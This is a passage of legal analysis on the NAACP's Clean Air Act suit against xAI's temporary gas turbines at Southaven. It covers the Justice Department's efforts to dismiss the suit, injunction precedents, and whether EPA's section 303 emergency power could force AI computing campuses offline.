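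The turbines' size and installation also make the exemption hard to defend. An SMT-130, one of the smaller models at Southaven, is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to the NAACP. By May, xAI had put its turbines on concrete pads, run gas and water lines to each one and installed 17 transformers.

xAI's side of the argument rests heavily on MDEQ's letter. The company told the Fifth Circuit that it had installed the turbines with the state's written approval, that they were "truly temporary", and that the area officially meets federal air standards, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi argued in July that the lawsuit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment, as reported by Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

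Congress created citizen suits partly for cases in which a regulator won't act. They would be of little use if a short letter from that regulator could block them, even though it seems unfair to penalize a company for relying on its regulator's answer. MDEQ also cited no rule in its letter that exempts temporary plants. Mississippi's plan has a type of permit for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, which suggests that they need one.

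On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. The ruling removed xAI's main defense, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. xAI could still argue that it didn't need the stricter federal permit for major polluters, because the rules require that permit before construction "of a permanent nature". The NAACP argues that the pads, pipes and transformers are permanent enough. It estimates that the 33 turbines on site in May could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the threshold for a major source.

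### The Justice Department argues for keeping the power on

The Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. Its lawyers argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law, including the choice not to enforce it. They did not claim that xAI was following the Clean Air Act.

They also argued that the lawsuit endangered national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told the court in a sworn declaration that Grok's continued operation was "a matter of paramount national security". Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that he said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in a letter that a shutdown would immediately disrupt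 the state's economy.

In August, Brown told the parties by phone that the government's motion to dismiss would fail, but did not issue a written order. The Justice Department treated the delay as a refusal and appealed. It also asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case, and xAI filed a supporting brief on October 12. The Fifth Circuit denied the pause because Brown had not yet ruled, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

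In a written order on October 19, Brown let the government join the case but held that nothing in the Clean Air Act allows the government to end someone else's lawsuit. Congress let federal and state officials block a citizen suit only by bringing their own case in court first and pursuing it diligently. EPA has brought no case against xAI. Brown also considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government had the power to end the suit.

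EPA or Mississippi could therefore have protected the turbines more effectively by suing xAI during the 60-day warning period and offering a settlement that let the turbines run while xAI finished the permanent plant. A court might have asked whether the government was prosecuting the case diligently, but the government would have had a much better chance of blocking the NAACP's lawsuit. Mississippi's July agreement came too late and was not a court case.

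The Justice Department tried again on October 23 by filing a claim against the NAACP. The claim asks Brown to declare that the lawsuit cannot continue over the government's objection, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Brown will probably reject the claim, since it repeats much of the argument that the judge had rejected four days before the filing. On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's version of the argument, ruling that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are not using the government's executive power.

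A higher court might be more receptive. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let private citizens seek penalties payable to the Treasury, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that this raised difficult questions about the executive branch's role and that the parties had not argued those questions. The government could eventually use the xAI case to seek an answer to them.

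### Would an injunction stop the computers?

By October 24, the court had not ruled on the injunction the NAACP had requested more than five months earlier. In mid-October, xAI still described the hearing on the request as upcoming.

To get an injunction, the NAACP has to show that it will probably win the case, that its members would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that an injunction would do more good than harm, and that it would serve the public interest. Brown's ruling on mobile sources makes it much easier to show that the NAACP will probably win. The NAACP also has evidence of harm, including that some members live less than a mile from the turbines, though xAI disputes that its plant has damaged the air.

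National security could matter a great deal to the rest of the test, even though it was irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the case the NAACP cites for the test, the Supreme Court removed limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm.

*Weinberger v. Romero-Barceló* (1982) is an even closer precedent. The Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the water pollution permit it needed. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for a permit and let the training continue in the meantime. Brown could find that xAI broke the law and still let the turbines run until the permanent plant is ready.

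Brown could also stop only the larger turbines, because in May the 14 smallest were the only ones with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides. At 13 MW each, those 14 could supply about 180 MW, enough for roughly 90,000 chips at 2 kW each.

xAI told the Fifth Circuit that if Brown granted the injunction, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". It said the Southaven plant also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company asking a court for help has every reason to exaggerate, and xAI has other computers at Colossus 1. Still, this is the best public evidence from the operator itself that most of the computing at Colossus 2 depends on the gas plant.

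An injunction would cover all the turbines it named, whatever fuel they burned, which is an advantage over closing a pipeline. But xAI would have to switch the turbines off itself. If it refused, Brown could impose fines or jail company officials for contempt of court.

Brown might also be able to order the gas supplier to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order for a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. A judge could argue that closing a valve to enforce an injunction is similar. A pipeline company would probably rather obey a federal judge than an agency with doubtful authority, because the judge's order would give it a strong defense if xAI sued.

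The injunction would last only until xAI got the missing permits. The company applied for its permanent plant's permit on August 22, 2025 and received it on March 11, 2026, less than seven months later. That plant should emit about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a sixth of what the 33 temporary turbines could emit. Once the plant is running and the last temporary turbines have left in July 2027, the NAACP may have nothing left to stop, although it could still win penalties for past violations.

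### If the government wanted the turbines off

The Southaven case is a poor guide to how long a government would need to shut down a campus. The NAACP has had to argue against the federal government, Mississippi and xAI. A government that wanted a shutdown would ask for the injunction itself, and if the Pentagon said a model was dangerous, a judge would probably give that opinion serious weight.

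EPA could already sue over the missing permits. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before suing over a violation of a state air plan, half as long as the NAACP had to wait. Its January statement supports the case. But a suit would work only against a plant without the right permits, so it would not help against Southaven's permanent plant as long as xAI follows its permit.

#### The Clean Air Act's emergency power

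Section 303 of the Clean Air Act gives EPA a faster option, which it can use even against a plant that has all its permits. If EPA has evidence that a pollution source "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare, or to the environment, it can ask a federal court to stop the pollution immediately.

If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, EPA can issue the order itself. It first has to consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. If EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows it. Private groups like the NAACP can't use this power.

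EPA has shut down large industrial plants this way:

- In November 1971, smog settled over Birmingham, Alabama. A federal judge signed an order in the middle of the night that made 23 plants stop or cut back, and lifted it after rain cleared the air.
- In May 2021, EPA ordered the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop for up to 60 days, after the refinery had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The company did not restart it and soon filed for bankruptcy.

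Cases about long-term exposure go more slowly. In February 2023 the government used section 303 to sue Denka, a Louisiana rubber maker, alleging that its emissions raised the risk of cancer. When the government dropped the case two years later, no court had ordered the plant to shut down and it was still running.

#### Could it cover a dangerous model?

Section 303 almost certainly does not cover the danger from an AI model. A government lawyer could still try the same kind of literal reading as with the pipeline safety law, because its endangerment sentence refers to a "pollution source" and does not explicitly require the pollution to cause the danger.

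But the same sentence lets the court restrain people who cause or contribute to "the alleged pollution". The act defines an air pollutant as a substance that enters the air, and a model's output is not one. A court would probably read the section as applying only to dangerous air pollution.

EPA could also rely on the turbines' actual pollution. Of the three main sites, Southaven would be the easiest place to do this, because Earthjustice says that by October the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. EPA would still need evidence of an immediate danger, such as very high readings at nearby monitors. xAI would point out that the area officially meets federal standards, and that EPA did nothing for months while the Justice Department defended the plant.

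The act requires every state's air plan to include a comparable emergency power. Mississippi could therefore order a shutdown at Southaven without waiting for EPA if the air became dangerous enough, and Texas could do the same at Abilene. Either state could include diesel generators in the order, which would make it harder for a campus to replace its turbines with backup power.
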